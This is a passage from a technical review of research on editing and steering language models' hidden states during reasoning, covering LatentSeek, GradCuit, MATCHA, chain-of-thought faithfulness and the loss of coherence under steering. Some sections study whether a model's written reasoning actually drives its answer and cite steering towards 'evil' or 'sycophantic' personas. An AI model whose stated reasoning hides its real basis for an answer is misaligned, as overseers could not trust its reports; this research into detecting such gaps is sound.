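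| Run by | Llama 3.1 8B, free text | Llama 3.1 8B, JSON | Qwen2.5-7B, free text | Qwen2.5-7B, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 50.2 → 78.5 | 69.1 → 83.7 | 88.9 → 90.1 | 66.4 → 85.1 |
| Egbuna and colleagues | 54.0 → 54.1 | 60.0 → 83.6 | 91.0 → 90.4 | 66.0 → 85.8 |
| Yu and colleagues | 81.7 → 82.6 | 76.6 → 78.2 | 89.2 → 90.8 | 79.9 → 79.1 |

In the six cases where the ordinary chain of thought scored above 75 per cent, LatentSeek changed accuracy by −0.8 to +1.6 points. Of the other six, which all started below 70 per cent, five improved by more than 14 points.

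In the first column, the unedited Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.2 per cent in one set of runs and 81.7 in the other, although Li and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both told it to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. The model's ability can't have changed, so the difference might come from the response limit (1,024 tokens against 2,048) or the way each group extracted answers. Either way, most of the 28-point gain in the original paper probably comes from problems that Llama could already solve under better conditions.

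Egbuna and colleagues' results show how much such details can change a score. Their method adds a fixed steering vector, the difference between the average hidden states of correct and incorrect solutions. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 76.0 to 91.0 per cent. The model also scored 91.0 per cent at strength zero, where the formula adds nothing, so something other than the vector must have produced the improvement.

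The edits may reduce a smaller model's accuracy. *LatentEvolve* reports that LatentSeek lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 71.7 to 56.0 per cent on GSM8K and from 60.6 to 49.3 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Yu and colleagues, however, found that the same model's GSM8K accuracy rose slightly, from 75.4 to 77.8 per cent. A weak model may reject many of its own correct solutions, which LatentSeek then rewrites.

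The choice of judge also has a large effect. When Li and colleagues kept the editing procedure the same but replaced the self-score with a separately trained reward model for mathematics, average accuracy on GSM8K in JSON was 64.8 per cent, compared with 77.2 for the self-score and 61.6 without editing. The perfect verifier, which uses the answer key, is the extreme case, and it raised accuracy greatly.

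A method that keeps trying until a judge accepts an answer will usually improve accuracy, provided the judge is better than chance and the attempts differ. Readable attempts can also improve accuracy. Across the 30 combinations of model, benchmark and format that Yu and colleagues tested, LatentSeek averaged 60.8 per cent, compared with 57.9 for an ordinary chain of thought and 62.1 for self-consistency, which samples five ordinary solutions and takes the most common answer.

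### GradCuit and its random walk

LatentSeek can't show whether hidden vectors do useful work beyond the words they choose, because its vectors have no other effect. GradCuit removes this restriction. It appends a fixed sentence to the prompt, "Let's think about this problem and solve it step by step", and runs the model up to a middle layer. It then adds an adjustable offset Δ to the hidden states z₀ of that sentence:

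z = z₀ + Δ

The offset starts at zero. The layers above process the altered states together with the rest of the text, and every token of the solution can attend to them. So an edit can influence the hundredth word without changing any of the 99 before it.

The model writes a solution, then checks its own final answer without looking at the reasoning. The reward is 0 if it accepts the answer and −1 if it doesn't. After a rejection, GradCuit updates the offset with the gradient of

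R Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, z, c)

where c is the problem and the sum runs over the whole solution. In LatentSeek, only one term of the corresponding sum depends on a given state. Here every term depends on every altered state. Since the search stops at the first reward of 0, every update follows a −1 and makes the rejected solution less likely as a whole. The model then writes a new one from the beginning, with at most ten updates.

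GradCuit produces better results than LatentSeek without garbling the text, at least in the printed examples. One problem asks for the odd number t between 0 and 23 for which t + 2 is the inverse of t modulo 23. The answer is 17, since 17 × 19 = 323, one more than a multiple of 23. LatentSeek changes the answer from 19 to 20, both wrong, and introduces the phrase "that that", probably by replacing the first word of "such that". GradCuit changes it from 20 to 17 in normal English. Its average over all 30 settings is 64.5 per cent, 2.4 points above self-consistency and 3.7 above LatentSeek. Evidently, a search among hidden states can improve answers without garbling words.

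Yu and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see where its gain comes from. They tested all five models on three benchmarks with boxed answers.

| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 60.5 |
| Added sentence, no edits | 62.0 |
| Added sentence, random edits | 64.2 |
| Full GradCuit | 66.6 |

The random version replaces the gradient with a random direction at every step, but still uses the model's check of its answer to decide when to stop. On the three models for which Yu and colleagues compare it directly with LatentSeek, it averages 60.6 per cent and LatentSeek averages 60.3. Across all five models, the averages are 64.2 and 64.1. Yu and colleagues conclude that the middle layer is a good place to search, even without guidance.

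The small size of the random edits suggests that they simply make the model try again with a slightly different solution until it accepts its own answer. Each random step has a total length of 0.001. The added sentence has about 13 tokens, so in Llama 3.1 8B the offset has roughly 53,000 entries, and a typical entry changes by about four millionths. The experiments use 16-bit numbers, and rounding probably erases many changes this small. But a tiny change can still alter which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, and greedy decoding then produces different text from that point on. The random edits were enough to match LatentSeek, although the added sentence accounts for some of the score.

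Reward guidance still helps. Full GradCuit beat the random version in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark and tied in the other, scoring 2.4 points higher on average. But the two versions also differ in step size. GradCuit uses Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, so its first step moves every entry by about 0.001 and has a total length of about 0.23, over 200 times that of a random step. Yu and colleagues state that they didn't match the lengths. Larger random steps might close some of the gap by producing more varied attempts, or they might damage the text.

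The comparison with ordinary resampling isn't well matched either. Best-of-five sampling with the same check averaged 61.7 per cent on these 15 combinations, below the random version. But it draws all five solutions at a temperature of 1.0, which makes each one less reliable, and takes the last one if the model accepts several. GradCuit starts with the greedy solution and keeps it if the model accepts it. The missing control would also start with the greedy solution and sample a new one only after a rejection.

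Yu and colleagues also use gradients to measure which words respond most to the altered vectors. The gradients were largest for connecting words such as "because", "therefore" and "then", and they infer that the vectors mainly influence how the model moves from one reasoning step to the next. But the softmax gradient is larger wherever the model is less certain of its next token. The model is often less certain at the start of a clause, where several connectives would fit, than in the middle of a calculation, where there are few alternatives. Connectives could therefore show large gradients even if the vectors had no special role in the reasoning.

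### LatentWeave and best-of-N sampling

*LatentWeave* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer match with ordinary sampling. It edits last-layer states as LatentSeek does, but in models that answer questions about images, and it divides the solution into four segments that it edits in turn. For each segment, it samples four continuations, scores them and updates the segment's states, repeating this six times before moving on. A penalty keeps the states close to their starting values. The edited states again affect the later text only through the tokens they produce.

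The method scores 4 × 6 × 4 = 96 continuations per question, so Meng and colleagues compared it with choosing the best of 96 independent solutions using the same scoring. On MathVista, a set of 1,000 mathematical questions with images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 65.9 per cent without either method, 69.5 with best-of-96 and 71.5 with the edits alone. Choosing among readable solutions was therefore enough to gain 3.6 of the 5.6 points that the edits added to the unedited model's score.

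The remaining two points are weak evidence for the edits. Best-of-96 starts from scratch each time, whereas LatentWeave keeps the parts already settled and revises the next one. A search over text could do that too, by resampling one segment at a time, but Meng and colleagues don't test this. The full method, which also gives the model a written outline from a second model, scored 72.0 per cent. It took 52 seconds per question, compared with 31 for best-of-96, and used twice as much memory. In the paper's parameter sweeps, the full method scored only 68.2 to 68.5 per cent with apparently the same settings, which is below best-of-96. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which is larger than the two-point advantage.

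The timing of the edits is more informative. Editing only the first 30 per cent of the reasoning steps raised MathVista accuracy by 1.1 points, while editing only the middle lowered it by 1.4 points and editing only the last 30 per cent lowered it by 7.1. Li and colleagues also found that edits helped less in the middle of a solution than at the start. If the altered tokens contained useful reasoning, they would be unlikely to do so much harm near the end. After an early edit, the model has time to recover and work through the problem normally, but a late edit can spoil a nearly finished calculation. Editing all the segments in turn worked best, though, so late edits aren't always harmful.

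### How models continue from damaged text

Research on damaged text suggests that models can often, but not always, recover from broken wording. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how models process input with missing, replaced or misspelt words. They tested small transformers trained only on clean sequences and five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Early layers show signs of repair at the damaged positions, and later layers gather the effects of this repair at the undamaged positions and finally at the output. In the pretrained models, a probe on the first layer's hidden states predicted whether the answer would be wrong, with an average AUC of 0.78, so the outcome depends partly on the damage itself.

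False content harms a model's answers more than bad grammar does. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) slightly altered a correct first reasoning step to make it wrong, and accuracy fell substantially when reasoning models continued from it. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models can sometimes correct such errors. A model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model inserted an error such as changing 1.5 to 15, and the first model continued as if the text were its own. The garbled openings that Li and colleagues print mostly contain broken phrases about what to calculate, with few numbers that could be wrong, which may be why the models recovered from them.

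In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe examined Coconut and CODI, which learn to replace written reasoning steps with hidden vectors, and found that the models often do not need these vectors for their predictions. A right answer after unreadable steps therefore does not by itself show that the model needed them.

### An experiment that would settle it

Because LatentSeek's edits act only through tokens, one could test the garbled words without editing any hidden states. The test would include every problem on which LatentSeek rewrote the opening, whether or not the final answer was right. An unedited model would continue from one of three openings: the garbled one, a paraphrase with the same content in correct English, or one with the same number of words randomly swapped for other likely words. The model's original opening and a freshly sampled one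 would serve as baselines.

The model should sample many continuations from each opening. With greedy decoding, the model would reproduce LatentSeek's solution from the garbled opening. LatentSeek often stops at an opening because its continuation passed the self-score, so the comparison would unfairly favour the garbled opening.

The openings must also not reveal the answer, because a stated answer can strongly distort tests of this kind. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights was right 98.7 per cent of the time when corrupted reasoning was followed by a line with the correct answer, but only 35.3 per cent of the time when correct reasoning was followed by a line with a wrong answer.

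If the garbled openings led to more right answers than their paraphrases, the exact words would be contributing something readers miss, as Li and colleagues believe. If the paraphrases did as well as the garbled openings and both beat the random ones, the benefit would come from an ordinary plan written in poor English. If the random or freshly sampled openings did just as well as the garbled ones, LatentSeek's gain would come from trying again and checking the result.

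## Whether the answer and the written reasoning can be changed separately

Cox and colleagues found non-entailments, in which steering flips the answer although the written premises stay true. The opposite case would be an edit that spoils the reasoning but leaves the answer right. Either result would suggest that the model doesn't get its answer from the reasoning it writes, but only if the reasoning comes before the answer. A model can't change a token it has already written, so reasoning written after an answer can't have produced it.

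### Keeping the answer and breaking the explanation

Jiang and colleagues search for small changes to a question that make a model reason wrongly while still answering correctly. They use this method, MATCHA, to test the "Decoupling Hypothesis", the hypothesis that correct answers often hide fragile rationalisations with no causal connection to the answer. They published the revised paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

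The prompt contains six or eight worked examples in which the answer comes before the explanation. The model follows the pattern, writing "The answer is 5" and then "Let's think step by step". The edit tries to maximise

L = L_c − λL_a

Here L_c is the cross-entropy between the model's original and altered predictions over the reasoning, so it grows as the reasoning changes. L_a is the same quantity for all the text up to the end of the answer. The weight λ is the number of tokens in the reasoning divided by the number of tokens that come before it. If the examples, question and answer are 900 tokens and the reasoning is 90, λ is 0.1.

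One version of MATCHA edits the question's input embeddings E in five steps:

E′ ← E′ + αε sign(∇L), with every entry of E′ kept between E − ε and E + ε

The sign function makes every entry move by the same amount, which α sets. The bound ε, which Jiang and colleagues give as a share of the embedding space, is 0.005, 0.02 or 0.03, depending on the dataset. Within these bounds, every vector still projects to its original token, so the text of the question stays the same.

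The other version changes the prompt itself. It inserts random tokens amounting to a fifth of the question's length, then uses gradients to replace the most influential ones with more disruptive tokens. A language model filters out replacements that alter the question's meaning. Human annotators agreed that the meaning was preserved in 88 to 98 per cent of sampled cases.

Jiang and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on SingleEq (one-step algebra problems), GSM8K and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need general knowledge). They edited only questions that the model had answered correctly. GPT-3.5 then compared the new reasoning with the original and judged whether the new reasoning was sound. The table shows the percentage of each outcome, averaged over the three datasets. "Split" means a right answer with wrong reasoning, and its percentage is MATCHA's success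 rate.

| Model | Token edits: both right | Token edits: split | Token edits: answer wrong | Embedding edits: both right | Embedding edits: split | Embedding edits: answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 56.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 | 29.3 | 15.2 | 55.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0 | 11.9 | 42.1 | 77.2 | 7.1 | 15.7 |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.6 | 11.3 | 50.1 | 67.5 | 5.8 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.1 | 3.7 | 42.2 | 22.3 | 8.8 | 68.9 |
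| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 42.2 | 11.1 | 46.7 | 30.0 | 15.2 | 54.8 |

In every row, the edits changed the answer more often than they separated it from the written reasoning. This also holds for 29 of the 30 combinations of model, dataset and type of edit. On SingleEq, embedding edits too small to change any token flipped 98 per cent of Qwen's right answers. The edits are meant to keep the answer fixed but mostly fail to, so these answers don't look especially robust.

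The loss may be part of the cause. L_a covers the whole text up to the end of the answer, and the answer is only a few of those tokens. When Jiang and colleagues dropped L_a, the success rate for Llama on GSM8K fell only from 14.7 to 13.0 per cent. Inserting random tokens without any optimisation gave 10.0 per cent.

The highest success rates are probably partly due to luck. With embedding edits on StrategyQA, the rate was 29.7 per cent for Llama, 24.0 for Qwen and 33.1 for DeepSeek, while the same models never exceeded 10.8 per cent on the two sets of maths problems. StrategyQA questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that can no longer process the question will still be right about half the time. With these edits, 49 to 58 per cent of the three models' answers went wrong, which is about what guessing would produce. One of the printed successes fits this explanation. Asked whether Woody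 Allen awaits the Second Coming, Llama answered "no" and then wrote "is a joke" dozens of times.

The judge, GPT-3.5, adds further noise. It agreed with human annotators on 74 per cent of sampled cases from SingleEq, 88 per cent from GSM8K and 78 per cent from StrategyQA. It was also instructed to reject sound reasoning if a stray run of numbers follows. But it doesn't reject good explanations at a high rate everywhere, since under token edits it rejected only about 6 per cent of the explanations that accompanied Qwen's surviving answers.

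In some of the printed cases, the model gives the correct answer but its written reasoning reaches a different one. In the paper's opening example, Joan has 9 balloons, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2. The edit inserts fragments into the question, including "amps-bal". The DeepSeek model correctly answers 16, then counts a fourth person called Amps-bal who has 2 balloons. It correctly adds the numbers from this misread question, 9 + 5 + 2 + 2 = 18, then writes that 18 conflicts with its earlier answer and that it will check the question again. In another case, a phone charges by 1 per cent every 3 minutes and needs another 40 per cent. The model correctly answers 2 hours, but mistakes minutes for hours in its explanation and gets 120 hours.

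Two of the listed successes don't meet the paper's definition, because the stated answer is wrong. In one, a dog's owner gives away 7 puppies and has 5 left. Llama answers 15, while its explanation repeatedly gives the correct total of 12. In the other, the average of three 4-inch heels and three 2-inch heels is 3 inches, but the model answers 3.2.

### What the order of writing rules out

MATCHA shows that explanations written after an answer are fragile, which matters to anyone who asks a model to justify an answer it has already given. But MATCHA can't show that reasoning written before an answer has no effect on that answer, because the experiment includes no such reasoning.

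Jiang and colleagues deliberately put the answer before the reasoning. When reasoning comes first, they explain, damage to it often spreads to the answer, which would make right answers with wrong reasoning hard to observe. That spread is the causal link that the Decoupling Hypothesis puts in doubt, so their reason for the design counts against the broader conclusion.

The unedited scores support the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B solved 24.8 per cent of GSM8K when it answered first. In the LatentSeek comparisons, a model of the same name and size reasoned first and solved about 90 per cent. The prompts and other settings also differed, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of about 65 points. MATCHA edits only questions that a model could answer without first writing out its reasoning, so it selects the questions where written reasoning was least needed.

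To see what happens when the reasoning comes first, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in one step of a chain of thought and made the model answer immediately. They measured how much this changed the probability of the model's original answer, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps altered too. A step's score is the average size of the two changes:

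score = ½(|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

A single chain of thought can mix steps that the answer depends on with steps that hardly affect it. On competition-style maths problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B and about 35 per cent of those written by the much larger Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.005 or less. Changing a step with such a score moves the answer's probability by at most half a percentage point on average. Removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered accuracy, while removing the lowest-scoring half largely preserved it.

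Zhao and colleagues then steered individual steps without changing their words. Their vector is the average hidden state of high-scoring steps minus that of low-scoring ones. Where a model had answered correctly despite an error planted in a step, they added the vector to that step's hidden states. In a reasoning model distilled into Qwen2.5-7B, this made 50 per cent of the right answers wrong on the MATH dataset, compared with 2 per cent for a random vector of the same length. Where the error had led the model to a wrong answer, subtracting the vector restored the right one in 69 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent for a random vector. The gaps were much smaller for a Llama model, at 14 against 5 per cent when adding the vector and 54 against 48 per cent when subtracting it. All these figures are from the layer that worked best for each vector.

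This result complicates the interpretation of non-entailments, because a changed answer with unchanged text doesn't prove that the text had no role. Here the answer apparently changed because the model began to rely on a written step that it had ignored. Adding the vector also nearly tripled the model's attention to the steered tokens. The evidence isn't conclusive, since Zhao and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success, not only the one that the planted error implied.

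A model's answer can also contradict its written reasoning without any steering. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* tested five models on chains of logical operators with unfamiliar names. On chains seven operations deep, Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned correctly but declared the wrong answer in all 31 of its errors. Some of the answers that don't follow from the reasoning under steering may therefore be ordinary mistakes. *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) suggests that such conflicts can arise because the answer also depends on memory. It planted misleading cues in the reasoning of reasoning models, corrupted the answers they would retrieve from memory, or did both, and found that reasoning and memory influence the final answer at the same time. How much each one mattered depended on the subject, the size of the model and how it was trained.

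### Scoring every step and the answer

Comparing changes in the reasoning with changes in the answer requires knowing which steps are valid, and a judge like GPT-3.5 is too unreliable to determine that. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) instead uses ChainSearch, an arithmetic puzzle in which a program can check everything. The model must reach a target by combining numbers from a set of six, using each at most once. It writes out each operation and the numbers that remain, writes BACK when it abandons an attempt, and ends with a complete expression.

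To make 425 from the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, the paper's sample solution first tries 6 × 75 = 450, then backtracks and computes 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425. Nwadike and colleagues score the final expression by its value and each intermediate state by whether the target can still be reached from it without backtracking.

Their illustration of a dead end is wrong. They say that 425 is out of reach after 6 × 75 = 450, which leaves 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450, but 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10) = 425. The error may be confined to the illustration, and it doesn't affect the scoring of final answers. But the scores for intermediate states depend on how accurately the program decides what is reachable.

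The model has 3 million weights, and the researchers trained it from scratch on this puzzle. It solves 71 per cent of test problems, and 96 per cent of its arithmetic operations are legal. From early in the solution, probes on its hidden states predict better than chance whether the final answer will be right. By the end, their AUC is about 0.94.

Nwadike and colleagues then tried to steer the model towards correct solutions with three kinds of vector. One was the direction learned by a probe, and another was the difference between the average hidden states of correct and incorrect solutions. They obtained the third by gradient descent, adjusting a vector v to make a valid final expression a as likely as possible after the model's own partial solution:

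v* = arg min −(1/|a|) Σ log P(aₜ | a₁ … aₜ₋₁, h + v)

They compared the three steering vectors on 256 test problems, which the model solved with and without steering. When they steered attention heads, the optimised vector corrected at most 5 answers and spoiled 3 others. The difference of means corrected 5 and spoiled 4. The probe's direction, applied to all 22 available heads, corrected 3 and spoiled 7. Steering other parts of the model gave similarly mixed results.

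Further tests, on 512 problems each, varied how often steering was applied, which heads were steered, whether the vector represented a right answer or a reachable state, and whether it was added or subtracted. None gave a consistent gain. Steering at more positions changed more answers, mostly for the worse. Tests of this size could miss an improvement of a percentage point or so, but they rule out an effect close to that of the "yes" and "no" vectors that Cox and colleagues used.

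The difference between the two tasks may explain why. "Yes" is the same word whatever the question, so one fixed vector can push the model towards it. The right move in ChainSearch depends on the numbers in each puzzle, so no single vector can contain the solutions to thousands of puzzles. At best it could make the model more careful in general, but these experiments found no direction that did so.

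Nwadike and colleagues count changes in the answer and changes in reachability separately, but they don't report how often the answer changed while every step stayed valid, or how often steps became invalid while the answer stayed the same. They could count both in their puzzle, though the results might not carry over from such a small model to one that reasons in ordinary language.

### Using small edits to find weak steps

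Small changes to the embeddings can also serve a more modest purpose. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, use them to find the places where a finished chain of thought is most likely to be wrong. They leave the text as it is, add slight Gaussian noise ε to the embeddings H of the question and the response, and measure how much the log-probability of each written token varies:

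score(xₜ) = Var[log P(xₜ | H + ε)]

The score comes from 20 rounds of noise. For small noise with standard deviation σ, it is approximately σ²‖g‖², where g is the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to the earlier embeddings. A high score means small changes to those embeddings change the token's log-probability a lot.

A low probability alone wouldn't show this. In one puzzle about football players swapping positions, the model begins a sentence with "At", which had a probability of only 0.25 because "After" and "Now" would have worked as well. Noise barely changed that probability. Earlier in the same response, the model wrongly writes that Claire is now "left" midfielder. Noise lowered the probability of "left" from 0.77 to 0.70 and raised that of the correct word, "right", from 0.22 to 0.30.

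A second version replaces the random noise with one small step in the direction that makes the whole response less likely. It then scores each token by how much its log-probability drops. This takes one backward and one forward pass, or about 0.3 seconds for a response that took 13 seconds to write.

Wen and colleagues tested both versions on responses with at least one wrong step. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong step in each, and a human inspector agreed in 94 per cent of 180 cases. On maths and logic problems with three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, the second version ranked the first wrong step in the top 10 per cent of steps in 34 to 45 per cent of responses. The figure was 28 to 40 per cent for random noise and 25 to 29 per cent for the best competing method, which perturbs the model's weights instead. On harder science questions, the second version found 32 per cent of first errors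 for gpt-oss-20b and 36 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B.

It also helped to repair answers. A Llama model got 43 per cent of 100 precalculus problems right by majority vote. Wen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 inspect the top 10 per cent of steps in the less certain responses and let Llama revise them, which raised the score to 51 per cent. Choosing the steps by low token probability gave no improvement.

More than half of the first errors fall outside the top 10 per cent, and a model can be steadily wrong. In one case Qwen read "second oldest" as "second newest". The first wrong token scored higher than its neighbours, but several other words, such as "ranking", scored higher still. The method also did worse than repeated sampling at finding invented facts in biographies. But the experiment can test the method's claim, since each flagged step either is or isn't the first error. The method measures how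 firmly the context supports each word, but doesn't show whether the final answer depends on that word.

### Stopping the edit before the answer

To settle whether steering can change the answer independently of the reasoning before it, researchers would have to steer the model only while it reasons, stop steering before it answers, and check every step. *Sparks of Rationality* offers only indirect evidence that steering can change the answer by changing the reasoning. Adding a vector for anger tended to make models assign more blame and recommend harsher punishment when they reasoned first. With reasoning switched off, this effect shrank, disappeared or reversed in some models. But the reasoning behind a judgement about blame has no steps that a program can check.

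A suitable task would combine features of the studies above. It needs an answer that a fixed vector can push the model towards, such as "yes", and steps that a program can check. For example, one could ask the model whether a long chain of additions and subtractions ends above 100, and build the vector from its eventual answers, as Cox and colleagues did.

Turning off the steering before the answer doesn't isolate the effect of the written reasoning, because the model can still attend to the altered hidden states of the reasoning tokens. The model should therefore answer twice, once with those states in place and once after an unsteered copy has processed the same text from the beginning. If the answer changes both times, the text alone is enough to change it. If it changes only with the altered states and every written step is valid, the edit has changed the answer in a way the text doesn't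 show. The edit might still work by making the model disregard its own steps, as the vector subtracted by Zhao and colleagues seems to do, and some earlier leaning could then determine the answer.

The steering would also have to stop before any sentence that states the conclusion. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) found that the final line of a chain of thought carries most of the chain's value for the answer. If the vector flipped only a closing line such as "so the total is above 100", the model would be copying its answer from the text. The same count is also needed without steering and with an orthogonal vector, because models sometimes give a wrong answer after a valid chain anyway.

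## Why steered text loses coherence, and whether it has to

Adding a vector to the hidden states at every token can make text repetitive, then ungrammatical and finally meaningless. For example, Cox and colleagues got unparseable answers at high steering strengths. LatentSeek's garbled openings instead came from replacing tokens independently.

The loss of coherence in steered text is usually attributed to four things. Steering pushes the hidden state outside the range that later layers received in training, and it changes the state's length. It repeats the push at every token, and each odd word becomes input for the next. Researchers have measured the displacement, the change in length and the effect of pushing more often. They have mostly inferred, rather than measured, that later layers fail because the state is out of range and that odd words make the problem worse.

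### How a push turns into repetition

A strong push can ruin text even if no later layer malfunctions. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified model in which the output head acts directly on the steered state. Adding αv then changes the probability of each token z as follows:

P(z) ∝ P₀(z) exp(αM(z))

P₀(z) is the probability of token z without steering. M(z) is its average log-probability in the contexts that supplied the positive examples, minus its average in the negative ones. As α grows, log P(z) changes at a rate equal to M(z) minus the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. This average rises with α, so most tokens become more likely until it exceeds their M, and then become less likely. Only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining probability.

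For example, suppose someone steers a model towards praise, and the model's only words are "the", "good" and "great", with M equal to 0, 2 and 3 respectively.

| Strength α | "the" | "good" | "great" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

At a steering strength of 2, the model mostly writes one of two words of praise. At strength 5, it writes "great" almost every time, even where the sentence needs "the". Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe a "sweet spot" before this collapse and found the predicted patterns in eleven language models. The peaks fall at different strengths in different contexts, so a single strength is unlikely to suit every token.

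### Displacement and length

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a steered state almost surely matches no state that any prompt could produce. Prompts consist of discrete tokens, so their states are scattered points in a continuous space, and a steered state will nearly always miss them. But this is also true when steering is too weak to change a single word, so the theorem can't explain why strong steering damages the text more.

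Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, assume that ordinary states lie near a low-dimensional surface and that later layers work less well on states further from it. Curves derived from these assumptions fit their measurements closely. That fit doesn't establish the assumptions, because the curves describe how the model's outputs change with steering strength, and a growing preference for a few tokens would also make outputs worse as strength rises.

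The change in length is easier to study. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, describe a steered state by its length and by γ, the cosine of its angle with the steering vector. If the original state has length r and is at right angles to the vector, plain addition gives a state of length

r / √(1 − γ²)

This is 5% longer than the original at γ = 0.3 and 40% longer at γ = 0.7. In seven models with 1 to 70 billion weights, the measured increase was also small at low γ and larger at high γ.

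The states' extra length doesn't seem to damage the text. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned every state to the same γ, restoring the original lengths made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text at high γ. It also lowered scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Lengthening the restored states by 20 per cent reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of about 1.8 at γ = 0.7. Scores for the steered trait varied by only about 2.5 points across the lengths they tried.

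They suggest that strong steering leaves too little room for other information in a state of fixed length. But lengthening the whole state doesn't change the proportion of steering to other information, and the layers in Llama and Qwen models rescale their inputs. A longer state may instead help by making each later layer's output smaller relative to the residual stream, which would limit the damage if those layers produce worse outputs in response to steering.

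### Repeated pushes and odd words

In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steer each token with probability p, so p sets how often the model is steered. In Gemma 2 2B, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with p. The hidden states also moved further from their unsteered values as p or the steering strength increased.

The total amount of steering doesn't alone determine whether text stays coherent. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) attributes collapse to large pushes that accumulate over layers and tokens. One of its baselines, MERA, sets the steering strength according to a probe's predicted error. On Gemma 2 2B, MERA's average strength was 0.28 on each of two sets of prompts, but perplexity was 3.9 on one and 18.1 on the other. In a collapsed example, the text begins normally and then breaks into fragments such as "for the" and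 "Here".

Odd words probably contribute too, since a model that has written a phrase several times is more likely to predict it again. But in these experiments the vector stays active while the words accumulate, so the two effects are hard to separate. LatentSeek's solutions often recover after a garbled opening, which suggests that odd words need not ruin the rest of a text if the editing stops. A direct test would be to have an unsteered copy of the model continue unfinished steered text and check whether the text becomes coherent again.

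### How much coherence steering costs

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and impressions of public figures. GPT-4.1 scored the responses from 0 to 100. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance to the question was 44.0 with steering and 78.6 or 82.4 with prompting, depending on the prompted model.

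These averages seem to include strengths from 1 to 20, many of them too high for practical use. Coherence fell towards zero across that range, while the target trait peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined. Results also varied by type of behaviour. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting the same model for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but much lower for public figures (51.4 against 89.1).

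Coherence can drop abruptly as steering strength increases. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 responses from Qwen3.5-27B passed a coherence threshold at strength 1, but only 63 passed at strength 3, and only 4 passed at strength 5. That experiment steered the first 16 layers at once, a much stronger intervention than steering one layer at the same nominal strength.

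Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six personas, such as "humorous", "evil" and "sycophantic". Coherence collapsed at lower steering strengths, and more steeply, when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. They think this is because an extreme persona lies further from the model's usual behaviour than a neutral one. Part of the difference may come from their coherence score, which also penalises made-up facts, so amplifying the "hallucination" persona would lower the score even if the text stayed fluent.

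Standard tests mostly failed to detect the loss of coherence. MMLU scores changed by at most half a per cent for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text was incoherent. Perplexity did not predict coherence, and scores on an instruction-following test fell only after coherence had collapsed. MMLU may be a poor test here because its multiple-choice questions need only short answers. Izawa and colleagues steered only the response tokens, so a short answer leaves little time for the effects of steering to build up.

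When a steered model has to write out a response, more coherent responses tend to be more accurate. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) steered two Llama models using features, which are directions that a separate network called a sparse autoencoder learns from hidden states. Responses with the lowest coherence score were right 30 to 35 per cent of the time, and those with the highest were right 70 to 90 per cent of the time. But the correlation across individual responses was only about 0.30 in both models, so coherence accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

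Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, compared three steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning in four models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They used each method to bring one of 60 concepts, such as carrots, into answers to requests like "Tell a story". In the base models, when steering succeeded, it made the text much less fluent, while prompting and fine-tuning brought in the concept more effectively and kept the text fluent. But all three steering methods were better than prompting and fine-tuning at removing toxicity.

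Steering had little effect on the instruction-tuned models. They followed the request, wrote fluently, and mentioned the concept hardly more often than without steering. This probably depends on the steering methods and strengths, because Cox et al. and Izawa et al. steered instruction-tuned models successfully. But the result means that fluent text can be a sign that steering had no effect.

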